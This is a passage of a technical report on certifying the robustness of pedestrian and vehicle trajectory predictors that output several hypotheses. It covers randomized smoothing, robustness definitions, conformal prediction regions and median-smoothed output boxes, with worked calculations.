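# Certified robustness for trajectory predictors that output several hypotheses

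## Predictors with several outputs, and what a certificate promises

Trajectory prediction means forecasting where a pedestrian or vehicle will be over the next few seconds from where it has been over the last few. Self-driving cars and mobile robots use these forecasts to plan their own motion. For example, a car keeps its speed if the forecast shows a pedestrian staying on the pavement. Most current predictors are neural networks. Because people turn, stop and speed up for reasons that their past positions don't show, many of these networks output several possible trajectories, called hypotheses.

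The input positions are never exact, because they come from detection and tracking software that makes errors. An attacker can also move in a way that misleads the predictor. A robustness certificate is a mathematical guarantee that the predictions, or their errors, stay within a stated bound as long as the observed positions are off by no more than a stated amount. Work on such guarantees for trajectory predictors is recent, and most of it is in three papers. *TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) checked unmodified predictors by sampling perturbed inputs. *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues, 2024) put certified limits around each predicted position. *TrajRS* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) certified how large a perturbation a predictor can take before its predictions stray too far from the true path.

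### One pedestrian, twenty hypotheses

The usual setting on ETH/UCY, a standard benchmark of pedestrian recordings from five scenes, gives a pedestrian's position every 0.4 seconds. The predictor takes 8 positions (3.2 seconds) and forecasts the next 12 (4.8 seconds). *TrajPAC* and *TrajRS* both use this setting. Bahari and colleagues used the TrajNet++ benchmark, which draws partly on the same recordings but has 9 input positions. Each position has two coordinates, so the predictor maps 16 or 18 numbers to 24. With K = 20 hypotheses, a common choice, it outputs 480 numbers. Most predictors also take the past positions of nearby people as input, which multiplies the input size.

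Two error measures are standard. Write y_t for the true position at future step t, ŷ_t for the predicted one, and T for the number of predicted steps. The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance over all steps, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step:

ADE = (1/T) · Σ ‖ŷ_t − y_t‖,  FDE = ‖ŷ_T − y_T‖.

Each hypothesis has its own error, and the usual practice is to keep only the smallest, which is called the best-of-K score. In an invented example with K = 4 and four future steps, the pedestrian actually walks straight ahead, half a metre per step.

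| Hypothesis | Distance from the truth at steps 1 to 4 (m) | ADE (m) | FDE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks straight on, a little slowly | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Veers left | 0.3, 0.6, 0.9, 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| Stops | 0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| Swerves and comes back | 0.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.1 |

The best-of-4 ADE is 0.25 m and the best-of-4 FDE is 0.1 m, each from a different hypothesis. If the second hypothesis ended ten metres out in the traffic, neither score would change. Adding a fifth hypothesis could lower the scores but never raise them.

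This effect can be large on real data. In *Latent Variable Sequential Set Transformers For Joint Multi-Agent Motion Prediction*, Girgis, Golemo and colleagues (2021) tested their vehicle predictor on nuScenes, a driving dataset, with forecasts six seconds ahead. The best of its 5 most likely hypotheses had an ADE of 1.43 m, and the best of 10 had an ADE of 1.05 m. The single most likely hypothesis ended 8.66 m from the truth on average, though this figure is an FDE and so would be larger than the other two in any case. Girgis and colleagues attributed it to the model's difficulty in identifying which of its hypotheses is right.

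A best-of-K score depends on which hypothesis was closest to the true future, so it can be computed only on recorded data, not during driving. Guarantees built on it have the same restriction.

### Numbered outputs and fresh draws

Predictors arrive at their K hypotheses in different ways, and the difference decides what a guarantee can even refer to.

Some predictors have a fixed set of numbered outputs. AutoBot, by Girgis and colleagues, learns a matrix of "seed" parameters for each hypothesis, and a decoder combines each seed with the encoded scene to produce the corresponding trajectory. Nothing is drawn at random, so running it twice on the same input gives the same trajectories in the same order. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2023) introduced EqMotion for pedestrians, molecules and human skeletons. It is also deterministic, and its last step is a linear map. Bahari and colleagues used both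 as base models, with a 20-output version of EqMotion. The seventh hypothesis of such a predictor is an ordinary function of the input, so one can ask how far it moves when the input changes. But the number identifies a seed or an output slot rather than a behaviour, so hypothesis 7 may describe a left turn on one input and a right turn on a slightly different one.

Other predictors produce their hypotheses by sampling. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) represents the future as a probability distribution. To sample a trajectory, it first draws a value of a hidden variable with 25 settings, each standing for a type of behaviour. For each time step, the network then gives a Gaussian distribution over control actions, which for a pedestrian are in effect velocities. The model draws an action from each distribution and adds the actions up to get positions. MID, from *Stochastic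 Trajectory Prediction via Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2022), is a diffusion model. It starts from pure Gaussian noise in the shape of a future trajectory and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the observed positions, adding a little fresh noise at every step except the last. To produce twenty hypotheses, it runs twenty times, each from different noise.

A sampler's outputs differ between runs even when the input is unchanged, and the seventh draw of one run does not correspond to the seventh draw of the next. A guarantee therefore cannot usefully limit how far hypothesis 7 moves, but it can concern something else, such as the probability that a draw lands near the true path. Fixing the random numbers would turn the sampler into a fixed function with numbered outputs. In Trajectron++, however, a small change to the input also changes the probabilities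 of the 25 settings, so the same random number could select a different behaviour.

### How far the input may move

A certificate holds for a set of perturbations, which papers measure in different ways that are easy to confuse. Let δ be the vector of changes to all observed coordinates. Bahari and colleagues bounded its L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, at R = 0.1 m for the whole observed trajectory, so their set is a ball. In *TrajPAC*, Zhang and colleagues bounded the L∞ norm, the largest single change, at 0.03 m. Their set is a cube, because every coordinate may move by up to that amount independently of the others. The conversions below are this report's own calculations.

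| | Bahari and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues, *TrajPAC* |
|---|---|---|
| Limit as stated | 0.1 m, joint L2, 9 steps | 0.03 m per coordinate, 8 steps |
| Farthest one position can move alone | 0.1 m | 0.042 m |
| Farthest all positions can move equally | 0.033 m each | 0.042 m each |
| Largest joint L2 size | 0.1 m | 0.12 m |

The entry of 0.033 m is 0.1/√9, and the entry of 0.12 m is 0.03 × √16, since 8 positions have 16 coordinates. Neither set contains the other. The ball includes a jump of 0.1 m in a single position, which the cube excludes, while the corners of the cube lie outside the ball. An L2 certificate would need a radius of at least 0.12 m to cover the whole cube. Conversely, a guarantee over the cube covers an L2 ball with a radius of only 0.03 m.

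*TrajRS* defines a separate L2 ball of radius r for each agent in the scene, but its certification theorem bounds the joint perturbation of all agents. If m agents each move by r, the joint perturbation has size r√m. A certified radius of 0.3 metres in a scene with nine people therefore covers all nine being off by 0.1 metres at once (own calculation), not 0.3 metres each.

Whether an error of three centimetres per position is harmless depends on how it shifts the track. A pedestrian covers about half a metre between two recordings, so the error is some 6% of a step. Sliding the whole track sideways by 0.033 m uses up the full budget of Bahari and colleagues. But if the pedestrian is alone, EqMotion would move each predicted point by only the same 0.033 m, because its design guarantees that shifting a whole scene shifts the prediction equally.

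Now take a very simple predictor, one that repeats the last observed step twelve times. If x₀ is the last observed position and x₋₁ the one before, the predicted endpoint is x₀ + 12(x₀ − x₋₁) = 13x₀ − 12x₋₁. An attacker who pushes x₀ one way and x₋₁ the other moves this endpoint by up to √(13² + 12²) ≈ 17.7 times the joint size of the perturbation. At 0.1 m that is 1.77 m. A predictor that extrapolates the average pace between the first and the last of the nine positions has the endpoint 2.5x₀ − 1.5x₋₈, and the same budget moves it by at most 0.29 m. (Own calculations.)

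Attack studies can use much larger budgets. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) let attacking vehicles deviate by up to 0.25, 0.5 or 1 m, but only along paths that a vehicle could drive. An L2 ball has no such constraint, and most of the perturbations in it are jitter that no person would walk. A certificate has to hold for that jitter too, which is a reason to expect it to look pessimistic compared with realistic attacks.

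### A guarantee against every perturbation

The figure of 1.77 m is itself a modest certificate, because it follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and holds for every perturbation in the ball. Testing the same predictor with 100 random perturbations of size 0.1 m, spread over all 18 coordinates, would typically produce a largest endpoint shift of about 1.2 m. Only about one random perturbation in 25,000 moves the endpoint by more than 1.5 m (own calculations). The test would therefore typically show that the worst case is at least about 1.2 m, but would give no upper bound.

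Serious attacks do much better than random guessing. The usual one, projected gradient descent, repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that increases the error and pulls it back whenever it leaves the allowed set. On a neural network, even this may miss the worst perturbation. Bahari and colleagues therefore treat the error their attack produced on EqMotion as a lower limit on the worst case, whereas a certificate gives an upper limit. In image classification, where most of this research began, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter pointed out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work. Schumann and colleagues added noise to the input of vehicle predictors, averaged the outputs, and measured how much this helped against their own attacks. Their results are useful evidence about those attacks, but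 stronger ones might still defeat the defence.

A certificate applies to one observed trajectory at a time and covers only perturbations within its radius. It also does not measure accuracy. A predictor that always output the same fixed point would have a perfect certificate, because its output never moves. Certified bounds are therefore meaningful only alongside the model's accuracy.

Certifying a large neural network is much harder than certifying a linear rule, which took one line. Exact methods, which determine whether a harmful perturbation exists, had not scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations when Cohen and colleagues surveyed them. Conservative methods may decline to certify a safe prediction, and in 2019 most of them also failed on large networks or worked only for particular architectures. Randomized smoothing avoids these limits by certifying a modified predictor.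 It runs the original model (the base predictor) on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added to each coordinate, then combines the outputs by a fixed rule such as the median. The result is called the smoothed predictor. The certificate applies to the smoothed predictor, not the base predictor, and can be computed without knowing the network's internals.

### The lemma behind smoothing

All smoothing certificates in this field rest on one fact about Gaussian noise. Let x be the vector of observed coordinates, let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate, and let E be any event that depends on the noisy input, for instance "the predicted endpoint lies on the pavement". Write Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The lemma says:

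If E has probability at least p under noise centred on x, then it has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) under noise centred on x + δ.

One can estimate p by running the predictor on points around the actual input. The lemma then covers all the inputs that could have occurred instead, without the need to run the predictor on any of them.

The proof that Cohen and colleagues give looks for the worst possible event: among all events with probability p around x, which one loses the most when the centre moves to x + δ? Compare the two noise densities at a point z. Their ratio, shifted over original, is

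exp( δᵀ(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ).

It depends on z only through δᵀ(z − x), that is, through how far z lies in the direction of the shift. Points behind x in that direction lose probability and points well ahead of it gain. The worst event should therefore consist of the points that lie furthest back, and these form a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ:

A = { z : δᵀ(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖Φ⁻¹(p) }.

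The boundary sits where it does so that A has probability exactly p under the original noise.

No event with probability at least p around x is less probable than A under the shifted noise. Take any other such event E. The part of E outside A must have at least as much original probability as the part of A outside E. Let t be the density ratio on the boundary of A. The ratio is above t outside A and at most t inside it. Moving the centre therefore multiplies the probability of the first part by at least t and that of the second by at most t, so the first part still has at least as much probability as the second. Adding back the part that E and A share shows that E is at least as probable as A under the shifted noise.

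The remaining step is to compute the probability of A. The noise along δ is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the boundary of A lies Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations ahead of x. Moving the centre forward by ‖δ‖ reduces this distance to Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ standard deviations, so the probability of A becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The figures in this example are this report's own calculations. Suppose that under noise of σ = 0.2 m the event happens 90% of the time, and the true input may differ by up to 0.1 m. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, the shift subtracts 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, and Φ(1.28 − 0.5) = Φ(0.78) ≈ 0.78. The event therefore has a probability of at least 78% for every perturbation of up to 0.1 m. Its probability is guaranteed to stay above one half until the perturbation reaches 0.2 × 1.28 ≈ 0.26 m. With the same 90%, the guarantee at 0.1 m would fall to 61% for σ = 0.1 m and rise to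 85% for σ = 0.4 m. In practice, the 90% rarely stays the same when σ changes, because more noise obscures the pedestrian's actual movement and usually makes the desired event less likely.

The formula does not include the number of coordinates because the argument depends only on the component of the noise along δ, which has standard deviation σ in any dimension. With 18 coordinates and σ = 0.2 m, a typical noise vector is 0.85 m long, far longer than the 0.1 m perturbation, but its component along δ still has a standard deviation of 0.2 m.

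The bound cannot be improved if p is all one knows, because the half-space attains it. Half-spaces also arise in trajectory prediction. For the predictor that repeats the last step, "the endpoint stays to the left of the kerb" is one. Noise of σ = 0.2 m gives that endpoint a standard deviation of 3.54 m across the street, and the worst perturbation of 0.1 m shifts it by 1.77 m, which is half a standard deviation and matches the 0.5 in the calculation above. For other predictors the lemma can be far too cautious. Cohen and colleagues constructed a classifier whose smoothed version gives the same answer everywhere, although the radius that the lemma certifies for it is arbitrarily close to zero.

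The argument holds for any event E. For a predictor with numbered outputs, E can concern a single coordinate, for example that hypothesis 7 ends less than 3 m to the left of the pedestrian's current position. For a sampler, E can concern the whole set of draws, for example that at least one of twenty stays within 2 m of the true path, or that all twenty do. Whether E happens then also depends on the predictor's own random numbers. The proof still holds if the probability that E happens on input z replaces the yes or no, and Cohen and colleagues state the result for both deterministic and random functions.

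## Which property of the set of predictions is guaranteed

The smoothing lemma holds for any event, so what a certificate guarantees depends on the event its designers chose. With a single output, the choice is mainly between requiring the prediction to stay near the truth and requiring it to stay near the original prediction. With several hypotheses, either requirement can apply to all of them, to the best one, to each by its number, or to the set as a whole. When the hypotheses describe different behaviours, a set can meet one of these requirements and fail another.

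In the invented example used throughout, a pedestrian reaches a street corner and will cross either the street on the left or the one on the right. A predictor with K = 4 numbered hypotheses forecasts where the pedestrian ends up. Only the sideways position matters, measured in metres with left negative. Hypotheses 1 to 4 end at −3.2, −2.8, 2.8 and 3.2. In the recording, the pedestrian crossed on the left and ended at −3.0.

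### Near the truth, or near the old predictions

Let x be the observed input and B the set of all inputs within the stated radius of x. For an input x′ in B, let Y_k(x′) be the k-th hypothesis. Let Y* be the true future and D the ADE or FDE between two trajectories. *TrajRS* defines two properties that compare the hypotheses with the true future.

All-predictions robustness: for every x′ in B and every k, D(Y_k(x′), Y*) ≤ s.

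Best-prediction robustness: for every x′ in B there is some k with D(Y_k(x′), Y*) ≤ s.

All-predictions robustness is the condition that *TrajPAC* introduced earlier as label robustness, except for the shape of B. It implies best-prediction robustness and is very demanding. At the corner, the two right-hand hypotheses lie 5.8 m and 6.2 m from the truth, so with s = 1 m the property fails even without a perturbation. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues note that models trained to cover several directions would need a much larger threshold. They added best-prediction robustness partly for that reason, and partly because accuracy scores and attack studies already use the best of K.

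Best-prediction robustness does not limit where three of the four hypotheses go, as long as the other stays within a metre of −3.0. All-predictions robustness is easiest to satisfy by leaving out alternatives. A predictor that put all four hypotheses on the left would satisfy it here, although the next pedestrian with the same past may well go right.

The remaining properties leave out the true future and compare the perturbed predictions with the unperturbed ones. *TrajPAC* defines pure robustness this way:

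Pure robustness: for every x′ in B and every k there is some j with D(Y_k(x′), Y_j(x)) ≤ s.

Every perturbed hypothesis must have an unperturbed one nearby, though the two need not have the same index. The experiments used a threshold of 0.5 m for this property and 1 m for label robustness.

Bahari and colleagues certify an output box for each hypothesis. For every k and every coordinate c there are limits L and U with

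L_kc ≤ Y_kc(x′) ≤ U_kc for every x′ in B.

The index k of each hypothesis matters here because the box for hypothesis 1 must contain every value output 1 can take, even if output 2 moves to output 1's original position.

### Hypotheses that vanish

Suppose an allowed perturbation changes the four endpoints to 2.6, 3.0, 2.8 and 3.2. Both left-hand hypotheses have disappeared, but pure robustness still holds because each new endpoint lies within 0.2 m of an old one. Pure robustness does not require each original hypothesis to have a neighbour among the new ones, so a car could lose its only warning of the left-hand crossing even though the certificate is valid.

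The repair is to add the missing direction:

Two-sided robustness: pure robustness holds, and for every x′ in B and every j there is some k with D(Y_k(x′), Y_j(x)) ≤ s.

For a given x′, the smallest s that satisfies both halves is the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of hypotheses. The table applies the properties to five possible effects of a perturbation (own calculations). The last column shows whether every numbered output moves by at most 0.5 m, which small output boxes would guarantee.

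| Effect | New endpoints of hypotheses 1 to 4 (m) | Best-prediction, s = 1 m | Pure, s = 0.5 m | Two-sided, s = 0.5 m | Each number within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small shift | −3.0, −2.6, 3.0, 3.4 | holds | holds | holds | holds |
| Left vanishes | 2.6, 3.0, 2.8, 3.2 | fails | holds | fails | fails |
| Right vanishes | −3.2, −2.8, −3.0, −2.6 | holds | holds | fails | fails |
| One hypothesis strays | −3.2, −2.8, 2.8, 9.0 | holds | fails | fails | fails |
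| Index swap | 2.8, 3.2, −3.2, −2.8 | holds | holds | holds | fails |

When the right-hand hypotheses vanish, best-prediction robustness holds because the recorded pedestrian happened to go left, and pure robustness holds because the remaining hypotheses were all in the original set. The index swap leaves the set of predictions unchanged, but a valid box for hypothesis 1 would have to stretch from −3.2 to 2.8. The swap doesn't affect a planner that treats the hypotheses as an unordered set, so the wide box is a false alarm for that planner.

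The other implications follow from the triangle inequality, which both ADE and FDE satisfy (own derivations):

- If no box reaches further than t from its unperturbed hypothesis, two-sided robustness holds with threshold t. The index swap shows that the converse is false.
- If two-sided robustness holds with threshold t and the best unperturbed hypothesis has error e, then best-prediction robustness holds with s = e + t. At the corner that is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 m. Pure robustness alone gives no such bound, as the vanished left-hand crossing shows.
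- If pure robustness holds with threshold t and the worst unperturbed hypothesis has error e, then all-predictions robustness holds with s = e + t.
- All-predictions robustness with threshold s implies two-sided robustness with threshold 2s, because every hypothesis, perturbed or not, lies within s of the same true future.

Two kinds of failure can occur even when all the properties that ignore the true trajectory hold. If all four hypotheses pointed right and hardly moved under perturbation, the boxes would be small and two-sided robustness would hold, even if the pedestrian walked left. The second failure can occur when the predictor also attaches a probability to each hypothesis. A perturbation could change the prediction from 90% left to 90% right without moving any endpoint. This would not affect any of the properties defined above, including those that use the true trajectory, but a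 planner that acts on the most likely hypothesis would do something quite different.

### What "every output" means for a sampler

For a predictor that draws its hypotheses at random, *TrajPAC* applies its two definitions to every trajectory in the support of the output distribution, which is roughly every trajectory the model could draw. This is a problem for Trajectron++, whose Gaussians give some probability to any velocity, so the support contains every trajectory. If the definitions are read literally, label robustness then fails for every s, even without a perturbation, and pure robustness holds for every s, since any perturbed output is also a possible unperturbed one (own argument). *TrajRS* instead assumes a discrete output distribution. In practice, both papers test a finite number of draws and attach a probability to the result.

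The *TrajPAC* experiments measure the distance from the true path to the closest of 20 draws, so a pass for "label robustness" essentially means that the best prediction is close to the true path, with exceptions allowed in up to 1% of cases. If each draw lands within a metre of the true path with probability q, all 20 miss with probability (1 − q)²⁰, which stays below 1% as long as q is at least about 21%. Nearly four fifths of the draws could therefore be any distance from the true path without causing a failure (own calculation, for a single fixed input).

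Pure robustness changes even more. For single draws, *TrajPAC* proves that every perturbed output lies within s of every unperturbed one, which is stronger than the definition. A predictor with hypotheses on both sides of the corner could not pass that test, since left and right are about 6 m apart even without perturbation. For 20 draws, the definition requires only that one of the twenty perturbed outputs lies near some possible unperturbed output. The sampling scheme in the appendix, however, draws one unperturbed output at random and compares it with the nearest of the twenty. This check would detect a vanished behaviour. If half the original draws went right and the perturbed ones never do, about half of the comparisons fail. But it would miss stray predictions, because the other nineteen perturbed draws do not affect the result (own analysis).

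The definitions in *TrajRS* concern the base predictor, but its certificate covers something slightly different, a smoothed yes-or-no answer. It guarantees that, for any input within the certified radius, the chosen event happens for at least half of the noisy copies of that input.

### On the road there is no true future

The definitions of all-predictions, label and best-prediction robustness include the true future Y*, so these properties, like best-of-K scores, can be evaluated only on recorded data. For example, the certification algorithm in *TrajRS* takes the true future as an input.

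Even on recordings, whether the recorded future can serve as the true one depends on what the perturbation represents. If it represents a tracking error, the pedestrian still walked where the recording shows, but if it represents an attacker who moves differently, the recorded future may no longer fit the altered past. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (2025) describes a vehicle whose altered past makes the recorded left turn physically impossible, so an error measured against that turn would mean little. This hardly matters for pedestrians and shifts of a few centimetres, but it would for perturbations of a metre.

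Output boxes and pure robustness need only the input and the predictor, so a car could in principle compute them while driving. This is realistic for boxes, because Bahari and colleagues report 0.1 seconds per prediction with 100 noisy copies on one graphics card. Their published multi-hypothesis figures cannot be computed while driving, however, because they use the true future to select the hypothesis whose box has the smallest worst-case error. Checking pure robustness with *TrajPAC* is far slower. At the reported speed of about 52 samples per second, the 42,000 samples for Trajectron++ would take about 13 minutes (own calculation).

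The meaning of pure robustness also reverses when it is applied on the road instead of to recordings. In a recording, x is the clean input and the perturbed inputs surround it. On the road, x is the sensor measurement, which may already be perturbed, and the clean input is some unknown x′ in B. Pure robustness at x then means that every hypothesis the clean input would have produced has a neighbour among those the planner receives. Suppose the measured input yields only right-hand crossings, while a clean input 5 cm away would have yielded both left-hand and right-hand ones. Pure robustness then correctly fails at the measured input. The one-sided definition therefore protects against lost hypotheses when a car applies it to its own measurements, but it allows spurious ones. The two-sided version covers both uses (own argument).

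### Where the truth will fall

A planner mostly needs information about where the pedestrian will be, and neither boxes nor pure robustness provides any. Conformal prediction does, through a different kind of guarantee. Given a trained predictor and calibration examples with known outcomes, it returns a region that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

Conformal prediction uses a score that measures how badly a prediction missed, for instance the distance between the predicted and true endpoints. It computes this score on n calibration examples that the predictor did not see in training and takes the p-th smallest score as the radius r, where p = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ and α is the tolerated miss rate. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) uses this rule for predictors that output a single trajectory. With 99 examples and α = 0.1,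 the radius is the 90th smallest score. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them does not change their joint distribution, the new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it is at most r with probability 90%.

With a single prediction, the region is a ball around it, which works badly at the corner. If the forecast is −3 m and half of all pedestrians go right, the ball needs a radius of about 6 m to include them, so it also covers everything in between. *Multi-Modal Conformal Prediction Regions with Simple Structures by Optimizing Convex Shape Templates* (2023) describes the same problem for a vehicle that may turn either way at an intersection.

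Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, solved this by drawing K samples and scoring only the nearest:

E = min over k of ‖Y* − Y_k‖.

The region is then the union of K balls of radius r, one around each sample, because the truth lies in at least one ball exactly when the nearest sample is within r of it. Wang and colleagues prove that the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

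The score E is a best-of-K error, the usual benchmark score, and conformal prediction lets the planner use it before the true trajectory is known. The planner need not know which hypothesis will be closest, but it has to keep clear of all K balls. In the reported experiments, raising K shrank the regions quickly at first and then slowly. All the balls have the same size, however sure the model is of each behaviour. *Conformal Prediction for Generative Models via Adaptive Cluster-Based Density Estimation* (2026) explains the equal sizes by showing that the method in effect treats the samples as centres of equally wide Gaussians.

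Zhang and Alanwar (2026), in *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty*, built a pedestrian predictor with several modes and took the minimum over modes of the worst standardized error in any coordinate, which gives a union of boxes. On the five ETH/UCY scenes, with a target of 90%, the boxes contained the true path in 89% to 93% of cases. Their volume in the 24 output coordinates was on average 5.5 orders of magnitude smaller than that of a single box, a factor of about 1.7 per coordinate (own calculation). The union of boxes from an ordinary mixture model was larger than theirs in four scenes and smaller in the fifth.

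A conformal prediction box looks like the output box of a certificate but guarantees something different. Bahari and colleagues point out that conformal prediction guarantees coverage of the true trajectory rather than limits on the output, and that it depends on the calibration data. Neither guarantee implies the other. A constant predictor has certified output boxes of zero size, wherever the true trajectory lies. A very accurate but fragile predictor has small conformal regions that miss the true trajectory once someone perturbs its input.

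Coverage is also an average over cases, whereas a certificate applies to a specific input. For example, if a fifth of pedestrians are at corners, regions that contain the true trajectory half the time at corners and always elsewhere still achieve 90% coverage (own calculation). The coverage guarantee also requires the calibration data to stay representative. A car that plans with the new regions drives differently, and the people around it may react differently. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) therefore collects new interaction data for calibration in every round of planning.

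### Coverage when the input is perturbed

Calibration on clean inputs does not guarantee coverage on perturbed ones, because a perturbed case is not exchangeable with the clean ones. Robust conformal prediction requires the region computed from the perturbed input to contain the truth with probability at least 1 − α, for any perturbation within the radius. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) formally defines this requirement and describes the usual way to meet it, which is to bound how much a perturbation can change the score.

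*Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (Jeary, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives two methods that use bounds from neural network verification to preserve coverage when inputs are perturbed. The first calibrates as usual, then scores each candidate outcome with the lowest score that any input near the received one could give. The clean input is among those inputs, so this score cannot exceed the clean score, and the coverage carries over. The second replaces each calibration score with its worst case under perturbation. This enlarges the region at calibration, so no verification is needed at prediction time. The paper tests both methods on image classification and reinforcement-learning tasks.

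The first method is simple for the nearest-of-K score (own derivation). Suppose pure robustness holds at the received input with threshold t. With probability 1 − α, the truth lies within r of some hypothesis that the clean input would have produced. At least one of the hypotheses the car has is within t of that one. Balls of radius r + t around the car's hypotheses therefore contain the truth with the same probability. If r = 0.8 m and t = 0.5 m, the radius is 1.3 m. Output boxes can supply t, so a certificate can be combined with a conformal region if the calibration uses the smoothed predictor for which the boxes hold.

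Smoothing can also bound the score directly. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) describes a smoothed score that changes by at most 1/σ per unit of perturbation, so the method raises the threshold by R/σ. Estimating that score takes many noisy copies of the input, and Jeary and colleagues note that the method often returns regions containing every possible outcome once it allows for the estimation error.

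*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025) avoids the estimate by adding noise once to each calibration input and once to the new input, then running ordinary conformal prediction. The lemma's event is now "the region contains the truth". With p = 1 − α, the coverage on clean inputs, the lemma's formula gives the least coverage under any perturbation of size R. The lemma applies to each case separately, with its own probability of coverage, and the bound still holds on average because it is a convex function of that probability. At R = 0.1 m and σ = 0.2 m, a nominal 90% therefore falls to 78%, as in the earlier example, and keeping 90% under perturbation requires calibrating for 96.3% (own calculations). The method works for any score, including the nearest-of-K distance, and for samplers as well as numbered outputs. However,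 the predictor receives a noisy track, which probably makes its hypotheses worse and the balls larger. The guarantee also holds only on average over the noise, so an attacker who knew the noise in advance could break it.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, the same three researchers (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) replace the smoothing certificate of an image classifier with a test calibrated on unlabelled data. Over many future inputs, at most 5% of the time will the test approve a prediction that a perturbation has changed. The test needs one run of the model, while the certificate needed 1,950, but it approved 56% of images and the certificate approved 70%. Like a certificate, the test concerns the stability of the output and needs no true outcomes, but its guarantee is an average over inputs, as in conformal prediction, and gives no assurance about any single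 one.

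## Output boxes for each hypothesis

Bahari and colleagues obtain their output boxes by randomized smoothing, in five steps:

1. Make n copies of the observed track and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of each copy.
2. Pass each copy through a denoiser, a separate small network that removes part of the noise.
3. Run the predictor on each denoised copy.
4. For each output coordinate, take the median or the mean of the n results. This is the smoothed prediction.
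5. Compute the two limits for that coordinate from the same n results.

Extra hypotheses only add coordinates to the output. Applying the smoothing lemma to each coordinate separately gives that coordinate its own limits. All the limits hold at once because the lemma covers every perturbation of joint size up to R, whatever its form, although the added noise must be Gaussian. Step 4 combines the k-th hypotheses from all the noisy copies, so the predictor must number its outputs.

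### The median and its percentiles

*Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced median smoothing for object detectors, which are networks that draw a rectangle around each object in an image. The same proof applies to trajectories.

Consider a single output coordinate, for instance how far to the side hypothesis 7 ends. Let U be the value that this coordinate stays at or below with probability Φ(R/σ) when the noise is centred on the input x. Now apply the lemma to the event "the coordinate is at most U". Around a perturbed input x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ R, the probability of this event is at least

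Φ(R/σ − ‖δ‖/σ) ≥ Φ(0) = 1/2.

At least half of the noisy outputs around x + δ are therefore at most U, and so is their median. By symmetry, the lower limit L is the value at level Φ(−R/σ).

Bahari and colleagues use R = 0.1 m. At σ = 0.08 m, R/σ is 1.25 and Φ(1.25) ≈ 0.894, so the box runs from the 10.6th to the 89.4th percentile of the noisy outputs. With 100 copies, one sorts the 100 values. The lower limit then falls between the 11th and 12th smallest and the upper limit between the 89th and 90th. If these lie at about −0.4 m and 0.9 m, and the median is 0.2 m, then the smoothed prediction is 0.2 m and no perturbation of up to 0.1 m can move it outside the range from −0.4 to 0.9 m. (A hundred copies only estimate the true percentiles, which weakens the guarantee somewhat.)

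| Noise level σ (m) | R/σ | The box runs between these percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 1.25 | 10.6 and 89.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 30.9 and 69.1 |
| 0.28 | 0.36 | 36.1 and 63.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 40.1 and 59.9 |

More noise moves the two percentiles closer together but also spreads out the outputs. For a linear predictor, the two effects cancel exactly. For example, the rule that repeats the last observed step turns noise of σ into an endpoint spread of 17.7σ in each coordinate. The limits lie R/σ standard deviations from the median, so they are 17.7R away from it, or 1.77 m for R = 0.1 m, whatever the value of σ. This is also the true worst case for a single coordinate. These results are this report's own calculations.

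A larger σ can therefore shrink the box only if the spread of the outputs grows less than proportionally to the noise. The boxes do shrink for the neural predictors that Bahari and colleagues tested, partly because the noise obscures the pedestrian's motion. At σ = 0.4 m, the noise in the difference between two consecutive positions has a standard deviation of 0.57 m in each direction, which is more than the half metre that a pedestrian covers between them. The input then carries little information about how the person is moving, so the output depends less on it. In the extreme case, the predictor becomes the constant predictor, which has a perfect certificate but is useless.

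The median also works better than the mean when the noise switches the output between two behaviours. In an invented example, a predictor with a single output ends near −3 m at the street corner for 70% of the noisy copies and near 3 m for the others. The mean is −1.2 m, between the two crossings, where no copy ended. The median is near −3 m. At σ = 0.08 m, the upper limit of the median's box is the 89.4th percentile, which falls among the right-hand outputs, so the box stretches across both streets. At σ = 0.2 m, the upper limit is the 69.1th percentile, so the box would stay on the left if the proportions remained 70 to 30. Chiang and colleagues value the median for the same reason: given two distinct rectangles, it selects one instead of averaging them. With several coordinates, this holds only for each one separately, so the smoothed endpoint may combine the sideways position from one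 copy with the forward position from another.

### Why the mean needs clamped outputs

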